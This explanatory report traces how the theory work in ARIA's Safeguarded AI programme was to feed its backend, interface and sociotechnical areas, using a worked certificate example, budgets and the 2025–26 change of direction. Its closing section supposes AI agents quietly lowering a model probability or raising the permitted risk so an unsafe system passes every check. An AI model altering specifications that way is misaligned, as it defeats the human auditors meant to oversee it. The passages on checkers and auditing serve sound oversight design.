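# How the theory work (TA1.1) in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was meant to feed TA1.2, TA1.3 and TA1.4

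## The plan of 2024: define the languages first

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds research at the edge of what is technically possible. ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and chose David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, to direct it. The aim in 2024 was to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan depended on mathematicians and computer scientists first defining a set of formal languages. Programmers would then implement the languages, designers would make them usable, and social scientists would work out how the public could use them to set limits on risk.

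*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis that laid out the programme, begins with the limits of ordinary safety testing. Before releasing a model, a developer can try a finite set of prompts and count the unsafe answers, or ask skilled users to provoke them. These tests can show that a model is unsafe, but finding no problem is weak evidence about all the prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions. A "gatekeeper" was to provide this bound by letting an AI agent act only where a proof, stated in terms of a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, shows the risk to be acceptable. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

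*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the general scheme behind such proofs. A *world model* is a mathematical description of the part of reality in which a system will act, including what is uncertain about it. A *specification* is a formal statement of what the system must achieve or avoid, often an upper limit on the probability of some harm. A *certificate* is evidence that the system meets the specification, given the world model. Certificates appealed to Dalrymple because they can be very hard to find but easy for a simple program to check. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for certificates, and people need to trust only the checker.

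ARIA divided the work into technical areas (TAs). TA1, "scaffolding", was to produce the languages and tools, TA2 was to train AI systems to use them (ARIA later cancelled this area), and TA3 was to apply them to real systems. Within TA1, the theory area (TA1.1) would define the languages and their meaning. The backend area (TA1.2) would build the software that stores, versions and checks models, specifications and proofs. The interface area (TA1.3) would build the tools for writing, inspecting and correcting those objects, and the sociotechnical area (TA1.4) would study how affected people and institutions set and govern specifications and acceptable risk. The sociotechnical work was originally part of TA2, but Dalrymple moved it to TA1 in a revision of the thesis because he saw it as part of the scaffolding that any successful application would need.

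### Theory before software

ARIA opened the theory area first because, according to its call for proposals of 11 April, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), most of the programme's thesis depended on whether the theory work made progress. Engineers cannot write a proof checker for a language until its proofs have an agreed meaning. The AI systems of TA2 were to become proficient in the same language, and a public decision about acceptable risk can constrain a machine only once somebody has written it in a form the machine can check.

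The theory area was to provide a syntax, a formal semantics and a notion of version control. The syntax meant the operations that build large models out of small ones, together with data structures that a computer can save and track through successive versions. A formal semantics gives every expression a mathematical meaning, so that two programs interpret the same model in the same way. ARIA wanted version control to record each change to world models, specifications, neural networks and proofs as a small patch, as programmers do with software.

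All this was to go into one text, a "dissertation-length definition of these languages", which the other areas would use as their reference. A single Creator (ARIA's word for a person or team it funds) would be the lead author and deliver the text in Phase 2 of the theory work, which ARIA planned for September 2025 to September 2026 at an estimated £1.9 million. ARIA explained in its *Clarification questions*, a page of answers to applicants, that it would wait until Phase 2 to choose the lead author because the best candidate would probably stand out during Phase 1. Nobody would therefore have the job of writing the definition during the first year.

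Phase 1 had up to £3.5 million, from which ARIA expected to make ten to sixteen awards. It funded more than that, and a later programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects. Each project had to take on a question that was plausibly critical to the whole problem, but none had to cover all of it, and applicants did not need to show that a complete plan for the languages existed. ARIA observed that researchers in mathematical modelling had split into clusters unfamiliar with each other's abstractions, and it counted this split as part of the problem to solve. Its remedy was to bring the Creators together every quarter to adjust their abstractions to one another, and it expected a cohesive solution to emerge.

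### What the languages had to express

ARIA's list of requirements is long and mostly tentative. It uses "could" or "may" for most items and "should" only for combining several kinds of uncertainty, composing models, and version control.

The list opens with the kinds of model that the languages might represent, including Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places, useful for concurrent processes), differential equations, Markov processes, games with many players, Bayesian networks, and hybrid systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It also includes probabilistic programs, with large language models as a special case. The same framework had to describe transmission lines, radio beams, epidemics and delays in business processes concisely. ARIA asked for representations that were practical to compute with, but said it cared more about the length of a description than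 about computational complexity.

Representing uncertainty required more than probability. A single probability can describe a coin that is known to be fair. If the chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the model has to include every value in that range, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommended it for modelling people. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them, so nobody has to predict which will occur. ARIA suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a baseline for combining probability with nondeterminism. It also asked for "partiality", which it explained to applicants as the case where a model yields no answer, for instance because a computation never ends or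 assumptions contradict each other.

Models also had to fit together. A system may switch between modes, two systems may run side by side and have to agree where they meet, or the output of one may set the parameters of another. Dalrymple gave the example of a lockdown that changes the demand on a power grid. Studying this means joining an epidemic model to a grid model, even though different specialists wrote them in different mathematics. ARIA also wanted the languages to state whether a coarse model matches a detailed one exactly, contains all its behaviour, or approximates it within a known error.

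ARIA asked for at least two certificate formats to begin with, and room for others. Its candidates included the output of SMT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be satisfied at once), branch-and-bound trees, and reach-avoid supermartingales. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced reach-avoid supermartingales, which certify that a system will reach its target and avoid unsafe states with at least a given probability. The paper trained neural networks to serve as these certificates and tested the method on three control tasks. To allow for a variety of formats, ARIA was willing to give up decidability, the assurance that some algorithm can settle every question posed in the language. AI systems would search for the proofs and might fail to find one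 that exists.

Version control was perhaps the most demanding item. A small change to one component was meant to produce a small change in the whole system and require only a small change to its proofs. Current methods do not work that way by default. *VeRecycle* (2025), a paper on reclaiming guarantees after a system changes, describes the usual way of making neural certificates as a loop of training a candidate, searching for counterexamples, and using them to train it further. With this method, even a small edit could mean repeating the whole loop.

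The list was based on an idea that Dalrymple called a meta-ontology. An ontology, in this usage, describes the kinds of things in the world and their possible relationships, and a meta-ontology is a framework in which people can write many ontologies. Ordinary differential equations are one example, since a scientist can use the same notation for planets and for fish populations. Dalrymple thought that people could not write a complex enough ontology by hand, and cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton warns against building human pictures of the world into AI systems. The theory area was to find a framework general enough to include differential equations, Petri nets and the rest.

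ARIA's precedent was Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970. Codd treated a database as a collection of tables with a fixed set of operations on them, regardless of how the computer stored the data on disk, and the query language SQL grew from that definition. ARIA wrote that, in the best case, the theory could do the same for uncertain knowledge. The comparison explains why the definition was to come first and an industry of implementations afterwards. But it somewhat understates the difficulty, because Codd was one author with one basic kind of object, while ARIA was asking 22 projects to reconcile dozens of formalisms. The revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, kept the meta-ontology, the reference definition and the comparison with Codd.

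### A worked example

This example is invented and far smaller than anything ARIA had in mind. A controller starts in the state *normal*. It moves to *strained* with probability 0.1 and otherwise shuts down safely, entering the state *off*. From *strained*, it moves to *failed* with probability 0.1 and otherwise to *off*. It never leaves *failed* or *off*.

These states and probabilities are the world model. The specification is that the probability of ever reaching *failed* must be at most 1%. The certificate is a function V that gives each state a number: V(failed) = 1, V(strained) = 0.1, V(normal) = 0.01 and V(off) = 0.

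To check it, one can use a rule that Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, state for much more general systems. (Abate and Giacobbe also lead projects in the theory area.) V must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any safe state its average value one step later must not exceed its present value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. Here the arithmetic is short:

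- From *normal*, the average next value is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01, which equals V(normal).
- From *strained*, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which equals V(strained).
- From *off*, it stays at 0.

So V never rises on average, and the chance of failure is at most V(normal), or 1%. Over many runs, the average of V starts at 0.01. V is 1 in every failed run, so if more than 1% of runs failed, the average would have risen.

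Now suppose engineers find that a strained controller fails with probability 0.2. The old certificate no longer holds at *strained*, where the average next value of V is now 0.2 but V(strained) is only 0.1. Raising V(strained) to 0.2 satisfies the condition there but violates the condition at *normal*, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 is more than V(normal).

| State | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.01 | 0.02 |
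| strained | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| failed | 1 | 1 |
| off | 0 | 0 |

The bound becomes 2%, so the system no longer meets its specification. Either the engineers improve the controller or someone with the authority accepts a higher risk. Two of the four values changed, and a good version control system would recheck only the lines affected. In a model of a national grid, the main difficulty is finding those lines.

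The new certificate also works for a nondeterministic model, in which the engineers know only that the second probability lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The revised V passes the check for every value in that range, so the 2% bound covers the whole class of models.

With four states, anyone can find V by hand. In larger systems, finding V is hard, and the bound it gives may be loose. Abate and colleagues give the example of a gambler who starts with 10 coins and at each step wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The true probability of eventual ruin is about 0.67, but one of their certificates proves only that it is at least about 0.62.

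### Can anyone specify real-world safety?

The proof above does not show whether the probability of failure really is 0.1. This was Dickson's main objection to the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic account of physics, chemistry or biology, let alone of people. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson also doubted that anyone could write some of the specifications. Even "misinformation" has no clear formal definition, because an authentic photograph can mislead when it appears out of context. Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of software-testing tools, made a similar point in the talk *Formal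 Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the scheme moves the problem elsewhere, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

Dalrymple had expected the objection that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, and his thesis says that TA1 existed to challenge it. He planned to do so by demonstrating a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could build and refine models and specifications of power grids or epidemics. Teams of people would audit the models. He also limited the early applications to phenomena that scientists already understand and can in principle predict.

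Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A guarantee can also account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is only about 90%. The remaining 10% chance of failure is far above the 1% limit in the example above.

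A better reply came later, in the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which distinguishes exact models from those that are merely sound. A sound model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. The essay also narrows the dispute by conceding that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Dickson's argument does not show that useful specifications are impossible for grids and supply chains, but in 2024 nobody had shown that experts could produce them at the necessary scale. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct". Dalrymple's reply depended on a working tool, which could be built only if the theory reached the programmers.

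### How ARIA judged the theory teams

ARIA did not set numerical performance targets for the theory area. Each team proposed its own criteria, which would typically be theoretical, such as proving three properties of a construction. Teams could change direction after discussing it with the programme director. ARIA also planned to survey all the programme's Creators confidentially twice a year, asking whether other theory Creators were using a team's results, whether the team was using theirs, how peers rated its collaboration, and whether its work excited people outside the programme. ARIA described the whole exercise as an approximation of each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each member of a group with the average difference that member makes to the joint result.

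These measures were sensible for an exploratory phase, when the main danger was that the 22 projects would diverge, but they included no test of whether anyone had implemented a result in software. The call discouraged proposals to build software, except for experiments, work in proof assistants and early research code. ARIA said it might later count how many of the applications teams' test problems a method could handle, but called such metrics speculative. It did expect theory Creators to help the backend teams formalise their requirements "in due time". Still, a theory team could score well on every question about the use of its results even if only other theorists used them.

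## The calls of October 2024 and February 2025: what each area was to take from the theory

ARIA described the users of the theory in two later calls for proposals. On 15 October 2024 it invited economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to join the sociotechnical area. On 11 February 2025 it invited software developers and designers to build the backend and the interfaces. Both groups were to start before the theorists had finished the reference definition.

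### The sociotechnical area: choosing the limit

The worked example above took a limit of 1% as given. In a real application somebody has to choose that figure and decide what it counts. In an early edition of the thesis, ARIA gave an example of a specification with a much stricter limit, which in words reads:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have done so had the AI done nothing) < 1/10,000

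To evaluate this, a program runs the world model twice with the same chance events, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. It counts a harm only if the same person is harmed in the first run and not in the second. Suppose the controller in the worked example fails in 1% of runs, but in two-fifths of those the equipment would have failed anyway. By ARIA's way of counting, the figure is 0.6%. Which figure a safety limit should apply to is not a mathematical question, and the theory area had to provide a language that could express either. ARIA expected this to require an extended specification language, because a description of a system does not by itself contain comparisons with what would otherwise have happened.

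By August 2024, ARIA had moved the sociotechnical work from the machine learning area to TA1, partly because it expected several academic groups with overlapping strengths to do this work and publish it openly, as in the theory area. By contrast, a single organisation was to do the machine learning.

ARIA offered £3.4 million for two to six teams and eventually funded six. The projects were to last up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA reserved another £1 million for a second phase to evaluate the social effects of the finished technology, with a call expected around late 2026.

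One of the problems it offered applicants was how a representative group of people could deliberate about acceptable risk. A single percentage is a crude way to express what people will tolerate, and ARIA was interested in adapting the societal risk curves common in nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve shows how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people may happen, so a society can accept small accidents more often than large ones. If people chose such a curve for the worked example, the engineers would have to change the world model as well as the limit. They would have to split the state *failed* into several states by number of deaths, and add time to the model, because the curve gives a frequency and the example has only a probability of ever failing.

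ARIA also asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where people's goals and tolerance of risk are irreconcilable. It did not prescribe a rule. A well-known one, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, measuring each gain against what that party would have without an agreement. In this invented case, residents and a grid operator choose between three controllers, and the safer ones cost the operator more:

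| Controller | Proven limit on failure | Residents' gain | Operator's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1% | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 0.1% | 6 | 2 | 12 |

The rule picks B, and the limit becomes 1%. But the result depends on the certificates as well as on what people want. If B fails in 1% of runs but the best certificate anyone can find proves only that it fails in at most 2%, the residents have no reason to prefer B to A. Their gain from B drops to 1, the product drops to 4, and the rule picks the more expensive C.

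ARIA named four types of output that the teams might produce:

- Mathematical theories, which could become problem specifications for training the machine learning area's verification systems.
- Algorithms, such as a bargaining rule, which could run inside the backend and the interfaces.
- Legally workable decision procedures, which the machine learning organisation could adopt in its bylaws.
- Philosophical or strategic insights, which could inform decisions about such AI systems in general.

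The theory area is not listed among the intended users of any of these. But risk curves and comparisons with inaction both affect what the languages must be able to express, so the theorists had reason to hear about them early. ARIA left this communication to the individual projects and the programme's meetings.

The sociotechnical work also depended on the theory mostly indirectly. According to the revised thesis, it would use guarantees that the machine learning area computed, and people would see them through the interfaces. Before a citizens' panel could weigh a proven limit of 1%, the theorists had to define the languages, the backend teams had to implement them, the machine learning team had to find a certificate, and the interface teams had to present the result. ARIA (2025) planned to give the machine learning work to one organisation, with a grant of £18 million, and to open applications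 in June 2025, three months after the sociotechnical projects were due to begin. ARIA chose the early start because it wanted the sociotechnical research to influence the design of the systems. The teams could study deliberation with made-up figures, but for much of their time they would have no real guarantees to show.

### The backend: turning definitions into software

ARIA offered £14.2 million for the backend and the interfaces together and expected to fund three to six teams. In the thesis, it had planned to pay one or two software organisations to draw up requirements for the backend, then make a much larger award if that went well. In the call of February 2025, ARIA merged the two steps into one award for the full period, subject to a go/no-go decision after 12 months.

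The backend teams' first task was to write a detailed requirements document with the theory Creators. ARIA listed what it expected the document to include, and four of the items correspond closely to things that the theory area was to define:

| From the theory | Software | Use in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal semantics | Type checker for models and specifications | Rejects a model in which the probabilities of leaving *normal* add up to 1.1, or a specification that mentions a state the model lacks |
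| Certificate formats | Proof checkers | Confirm that V never rises on average from a safe state |
| Patches | Distributed version control | Records the change from 0.1 to 0.2 and finds the values of V that need revision |
| Operations for composing models | Category-theory code for graphics processors (GPUs) | Joins the controller to a model of the grid |

For the proof checkers, ARIA named several existing formats, including the output of SMT solvers, neural barrier certificates (neural networks that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones), proofs in Lean (a language for computer-checked mathematics), and eRHL. eRHL is a logic for comparing two probabilistic programs, so it might suit the comparison between an AI controller and an idle one. ARIA also wanted to be able to add new proof systems from the theory area.

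Version control shows why the backend needed the theory's semantics. In a distributed system, people edit separate copies and the software merges their changes. Suppose Alice learns that a strained controller fails with probability 0.2, and sets V(strained) to 0.2 and V(normal) to 0.02. Meanwhile, Bob improves the controller so that it becomes strained with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, and lowers V(normal) to 0.005. The merged model should contain both new probabilities, but the software has to choose a value for V(normal). Bob's 0.005 is too low, because the average next value from *normal* is now 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Alice's 0.02 is valid but proves only that the failure probability is at most 2%. The best value is 0.01, which shows that the merged system meets the 1% limit, but a program that compares only lines of text cannot find it because neither Alice nor Bob wrote it.

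The GPU code translated the mathematics most directly. Category theory studies structures through the maps between them, and one of its operations, the colimit, glues objects together along the parts they share. An engineer could use it to join a controller and a grid at a switch that belongs to both. ARIA wanted such operations to run fast on GPUs, including "double" versions for settings with two kinds of map, such as one for connecting systems and another for comparing them.

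The backend was later meant to serve the machine learning area too. An AI system in training would submit a neural network with a claim about the network's safety, and the backend would either verify the claim or return a counterexample or a useful error message. The backend teams might also have to compile verified networks into programs ready for use. This matters because a proof about a network concerns a mathematical function, which the program running on a real machine may not compute exactly.

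Developers could begin at once on the software that did not depend on the new theory: encryption, permissions, checkers for existing proof formats, and the system through which people and AI assistants would edit the same models. For that editing system, ARIA pointed to the AI programming tools Cursor and Windsurf. The type checker, the rules for merging and much of the category-theory code had to wait until the theorists settled what a model was.

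### The interfaces: letting people use the definitions

ARIA told the interface teams to gather requirements from Creators in other areas, especially backend, sociotechnical, machine learning and applications. It did not single out theory, so the theory would reach the interfaces mainly through the backend. One exception was ARIA's example of an early component, a tool for manipulating string diagrams directly on screen. Several theory projects study these diagrams, which show processes as boxes and what passes between them as wires.

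The uses ARIA listed cover most of a specification's life. In the worked example, a grid operator might first say that the controller should almost never fail. An interface for eliciting specifications would help the operator turn this into a limit on the probability of reaching *failed*, then explain the limit, perhaps as one failure in every hundred runs. An engineer auditing the model would see the figure 0.1 for a strained controller and could correct it to 0.2 using maintenance records.

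The proof checker would then reject the old certificate. A good interface would show the engineer where the proof failed, since the rejection alone would not help much. It would highlight *strained*, where V is 0.1 but its average next value is 0.2, and replay a run from *normal* through *strained* to *failed*. The engineer could then ask for a better controller, or take the 2% figure back to the people who had set the limit.

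Once the system was running, another interface would compare incoming data with the model. This comparison came closest to answering Dickson's objection that a proof does not show whether the model's numbers are right. Suppose nobody had corrected the 0.1, and the monitor recorded 20 failures in 100 cases of strain. If the true probability were 0.1, a sample of 100 would contain that many failures only about once in 500 times, so the monitor could raise an alarm. But the controller becomes strained in only one run in ten, so it would take about 1,000 runs to collect those 100 cases, and 20 of the runs would have ended in failure. Monitoring works better for things that happen often, such as the strain itself.

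ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from Creators across the programme, who would rate the features' relevance, usefulness and performance. At the go/no-go decision, each team had to show that it could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. These criteria were stricter about practical use than the measures for the theory area. But the thesis had promised a tool for experts who are not mathematicians, and most Creators were specialists, so only some of the reviewers, chiefly those in the applications area, would resemble the intended users.

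### Open tools, secret training

The backend and interface teams had to publish on the same terms as the theorists. ARIA required them to release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences and let users choose between the two. Both licences allow anyone to reuse and change the code. Other work would carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence, and patent owners had to pledge not to use their patents aggressively. The sociotechnical teams had to make their publications open-access and their software open-source, but ARIA did not name licences for them. Under these terms, a backend team could build on a theorist's research code without negotiating for it, and another team could take over the software if ARIA ended a project.

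ARIA also hoped that TA1 would become the platform for a global system in which countries and companies could check each other's claims about AI, and thought that a patchwork of proprietary rights would hinder this. The machine learning area, by contrast, was to work in strict secrecy, because ARIA believed that the area's results could also make AI easier to misuse.

Certificates make this combination possible. A secret AI system could find the function V for a national grid, and a foreign regulator could check it with open software. The regulator would still need the world model, but ARIA allowed applications teams to keep their models proprietary. In a footnote to the early edition of the thesis, ARIA suggested that parties who distrust each other might get round this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.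 The proofs required a substantial but falling amount of computation.

### The planned calendar

| Work | Planned dates | Planned budget |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, Phase 1 | until September 2025 | up to £3.5m |
| Theory, Phase 2, including the reference definition | September 2025 to September 2026 | about £1.9m |
| Sociotechnical, Phase 1 | March 2025 to about September 2026 | £3.4m |
| Backend | June 2025 to about September 2027 (27 months) | £14.2m, shared with interfaces |
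| Interfaces | June 2025 to about December 2027 (30 months) | shared with backend |

The planned dates do not follow the sequence ARIA describes on its page of funded projects, in which the other areas produce models, specifications and certificates once the theory is in place. The backend teams were to start about 15 months before the reference definition was due and would have about a year left after the due date. Their go/no-go decision would come around June 2026, three months before the definition was due. In their first three months, the theory area would still be in Phase 1, without a lead author for the definition. The sociotechnical projects would end at about the time the definition appeared.

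The overlap would have been longer if ARIA had issued the backend call in 2024, as it expected to in April of that year. The revised start in early June 2025 could also have slipped to July, because ARIA planned to notify the successful applicants on 7 May and allowed up to eight weeks for signing contracts.

If the backend teams had waited until September 2026 to start, their 27 months would have run until December 2028. Starting earlier also meant that programmers could warn the theorists early if an operation was too slow or a definition was ambiguous. ARIA planned quarterly workshops where teams would agree on the syntax and semantics of whatever passed between them, and about five of these could have taken place between June 2025 and September 2026. ARIA also warned applicants that some requirements would become clear only as the work progressed. Its go/no-go test for the backend allowed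 for this, since it was based on how thoroughly a team had gathered and defined the requirements, and a team could pass without finished software.

Developers risked building on definitions that later changed. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants noted that two existing ways of combining probability, nondeterminism and partiality are not commutative, which means that swapping two steps can change the result. They asked whether there was a commutative version. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and an opponent names heads or tails. An opponent who chooses before the toss is right half the time, but one who chooses after seeing the coin can be right every time, so a worst-case guarantee has to allow for 50% in one order and 100% in the other. Software often reorders steps to save time, and here this could make a valid guarantee false. Until the theorists chose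 one approach, the backend developers could not know which reorderings were safe, and a later change might force them to rewrite the proof checker and recheck every stored certificate.

On balance, ARIA was right to start the backend early, since part of it did not depend on the theory and the work on requirements could expose disagreements among the 22 theory projects. The weakness was that neither the theory call nor the backend call set a date for a preliminary definition, although ARIA had considered in the thesis letting areas begin with preliminary versions of what they needed from each other. The backend teams would have to present comprehensive requirements for an unfinished language, and any delay in the theory would shorten the single year they had to implement it.

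## The change of direction, November 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the machine learning area, which was to train AI systems to write models and find certificates. ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals for the £18 million grant. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. He now expected developers to produce many of the needed abilities soon without ARIA's help, and told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

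ARIA's bet on general-purpose models has proved right for software. When it called for cybersecurity projects in May 2026, ARIA cited a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing verified code. Five months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But ARIA had also wanted the machine learning area to help experts model complex real-world systems and to train verifiable autonomous systems. Success with compiled code is much weaker evidence that a general-purpose model can do this work for a power grid.

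ARIA gave up some control in exchange. It had expected the machine learning organisation to have a diverse board overseeing how it developed, deployed and released its technology, and it had planned to keep the work secret to prevent misuse. Commercial developers have no obligation to ARIA to set up such a board or keep their work secret. Dalrymple now wanted to publish the TA1 tools so that these developers could train their models on them. A proof checker gives better feedback than a set of tests, because a program can pass the tests by a trick but a proof has to cover every case. If the training worked, future models would be better at using the tools, but it would also spread abilities that ARIA had once meant to develop in secret.

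### A new goal and a new director

ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1, hoping to widen its scope and speed up delivery. Dalrymple had originally aimed the tools at controllers for physical systems. He now also wanted them to verify software and hardware, and to make systems of many AI agents auditable.

ARIA had also dropped the gatekeeper as the programme's main goal by May 2026, when it published version 2.0 of the thesis. It judged that countries were less likely to agree in time on releasing powerful AI only through gatekeepers, and turned to making society more resilient. The tools were now mainly for checking what AI systems produce, such as code, chip designs and scientific models.

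The applications area changed for a related reason. ARIA had wanted it to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that developers might keep the most dangerous systems from the public. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. It abandoned a planned second call for work on physical systems, let the existing projects run to their scheduled end, and made cybersecurity the priority.

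Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as director. On 30 April, ARIA (2026) described the change as recent. Ammann had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began and had helped run it, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA said at the handover that the contracts, funding and objectives of TA1 Creators would not change. This is hard to reconcile with its new description of the backend, but the contracts were probably broad enough to allow the new work, since the backend teams' first task was to work out what the software should do.

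Version 2.0 also renumbered the areas. In ARIA's earlier documents TA2 means machine learning, and in later ones it means applications, which used to be TA3.

### What the theory area still owed

The theory area's task hardly changed. ARIA still wanted the reference definition, but stated more precisely what the languages should cover. They should allow infinite and continuous state spaces, provided these are σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover the whole space. The number line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on cover it.

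ARIA added a library of composability results, which are theorems about what proofs for the parts of a system imply for the whole. Suppose a site runs two copies of the controller from the worked example, and a state is unsafe if at least one has failed. Adding their two V functions gives a certificate for the site, so engineers don't have to search for a new one. The sum is at least 1 whenever either controller has failed, and it never rises on average from a safe state. It starts at 0.01 + 0.01, so the chance that either controller ever fails is at most 2%. This argument relies on neither controller affecting the other's probabilities. If strain on one makes the other more likely to fail, engineers need a theorem with explicit assumptions about each part's neighbour.

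Such a library would suit AI agents, because they could certify small pieces in parallel and then combine the results. In version 2.0, ARIA set no date for the library or the definition, although the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list of the programme's teams, still gives the definition as the theory area's intended output.

### A backend designed for AI agents

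ARIA first described the backend as "the computational implementation of the theoretical frameworks". In version 2.0, ARIA based the design on who would use it instead. Existing proof software was made for people, while the new backend has to serve many AI agents working in parallel on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. ARIA set five aims for the backend.

It proposes replacing text files with structured objects. A text file would hold the worked example as lines of characters. The backend would store each transition as an object with a starting state, an end state and a probability, much as a compiler represents a program internally. An agent could then request every transition from a safe state into *failed* without reading the whole model, which matters when there are millions of transitions.

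Merging would use the same objects. In the Alice and Bob example above, a text-based tool can report only that both edited V(normal), but the new backend would report which rule Bob's value breaks. It would also keep abandoned branches so agents could avoid repeating each other's failed attempts.

ARIA's third aim is for the backend to reject unproved claims, just as an ordinary database can reject a withdrawal that would leave an account below zero. An agent recording that the chance of failure is at most 1% would have to attach V, and the backend would check V before storing the claim. Every stored theorem would then be true, as long as the checker works and its axioms hold. The backend would recheck only what a change affects, as ARIA had wanted in 2024.

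Checking also has to be fast, because agents search for proofs largely by trial and error. An agent that tries 10,000 candidates waits almost three hours if each check takes a second, but only ten seconds if each takes a millisecond. ARIA therefore wants to run the checker close to the world model, possibly on the same machines as the language model that proposes the proofs, and to check many parts of a proof at once. For example, the conditions on V at *normal*, *strained* and *off* don't depend on one another, so three processors could check them at the same time.

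Finally, each agent would work on its own copy of the data and send its changes to the others later, so that no agent has to wait for a slow network. This makes it harder to guarantee that every stored theorem is true. Bob's certificate, for example, is valid in his own copy but not in the merged model. The backend could tie each theorem to the version of the model it describes, but then the merged model has no guarantee until an agent proves one. Otherwise, the backend has to check every merge as carefully as a new write, which loses some of the speed gained by working on separate copies.

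ARIA also wants the backend to store neural certificates beside the models they certify, and to supply agents with the counterexamples when certificates fail.

### How much of the backend needs the theory?

Much of this technology already exists, and ARIA presents the backend largely as a job of integrating it. The new theory matters most where models are uncertain or come from different fields:

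| Aim | Existing starting point | What the new theory could add |
|---|---|---|
| Structured objects | Compilers and proof assistants | One structure for joining, say, a grid model to an epidemic model |
| Merging by meaning | Automerge, which merges edits to shared data | Rules for when two changes to an uncertain model are compatible |
| Writes that carry proofs | Database constraints, Lean, SMT proof checkers | Shared certificate formats for probability combined with nondeterminism |
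| Parallel checking | Parallel computing and small proof checkers | Theorems for splitting a proof about a large system into parts |
| Local copies | Distributed databases | Very little |

A backend team could therefore build all five features for ordinary software without consulting the reference definition, using Lean to give programs and proofs their meaning. Programmers can even write probabilistic models in Lean, since it is a general language for mathematics, but they would have to build up each kind of model separately, which the theory was meant to spare them.

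The new design makes the backend less vulnerable to delays in the theory, but it also makes the theory easier to leave out. If developers settle on Lean's structures before the definition is ready, the theorists may have to fit their languages to the software, which would reverse the order ARIA planned in 2024.

### A few people auditing many agents

The original interfaces were meant to help different kinds of users work with the backend and the machine learning systems. In version 2.0 they let a small team direct and audit a much larger number of AI agents. If 100 agents each make 50 changes a day, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each change can check 96 of the 5,000 in an eight-hour day.

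ARIA expects people to focus on specifications and assumptions, because the checker can check the proofs. In the worked example, an agent may change V freely, since the checker will reject a bad one. But if an agent lowers the probability of strain from 0.1 to 0.05 without evidence, or raises the permitted risk from 1% to 2%, an unsafe system can pass every check. If only one change in 100 is like this, the reviewer still has 50 to examine. The interface has to find those 50 and show where each came from.

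The interface teams need software that separates assumptions from proved results, and existing proof assistants already do this. They need the theory more for authoring, where ARIA still wants people to move between text and diagrams of the same model.

### Applications that need not wait

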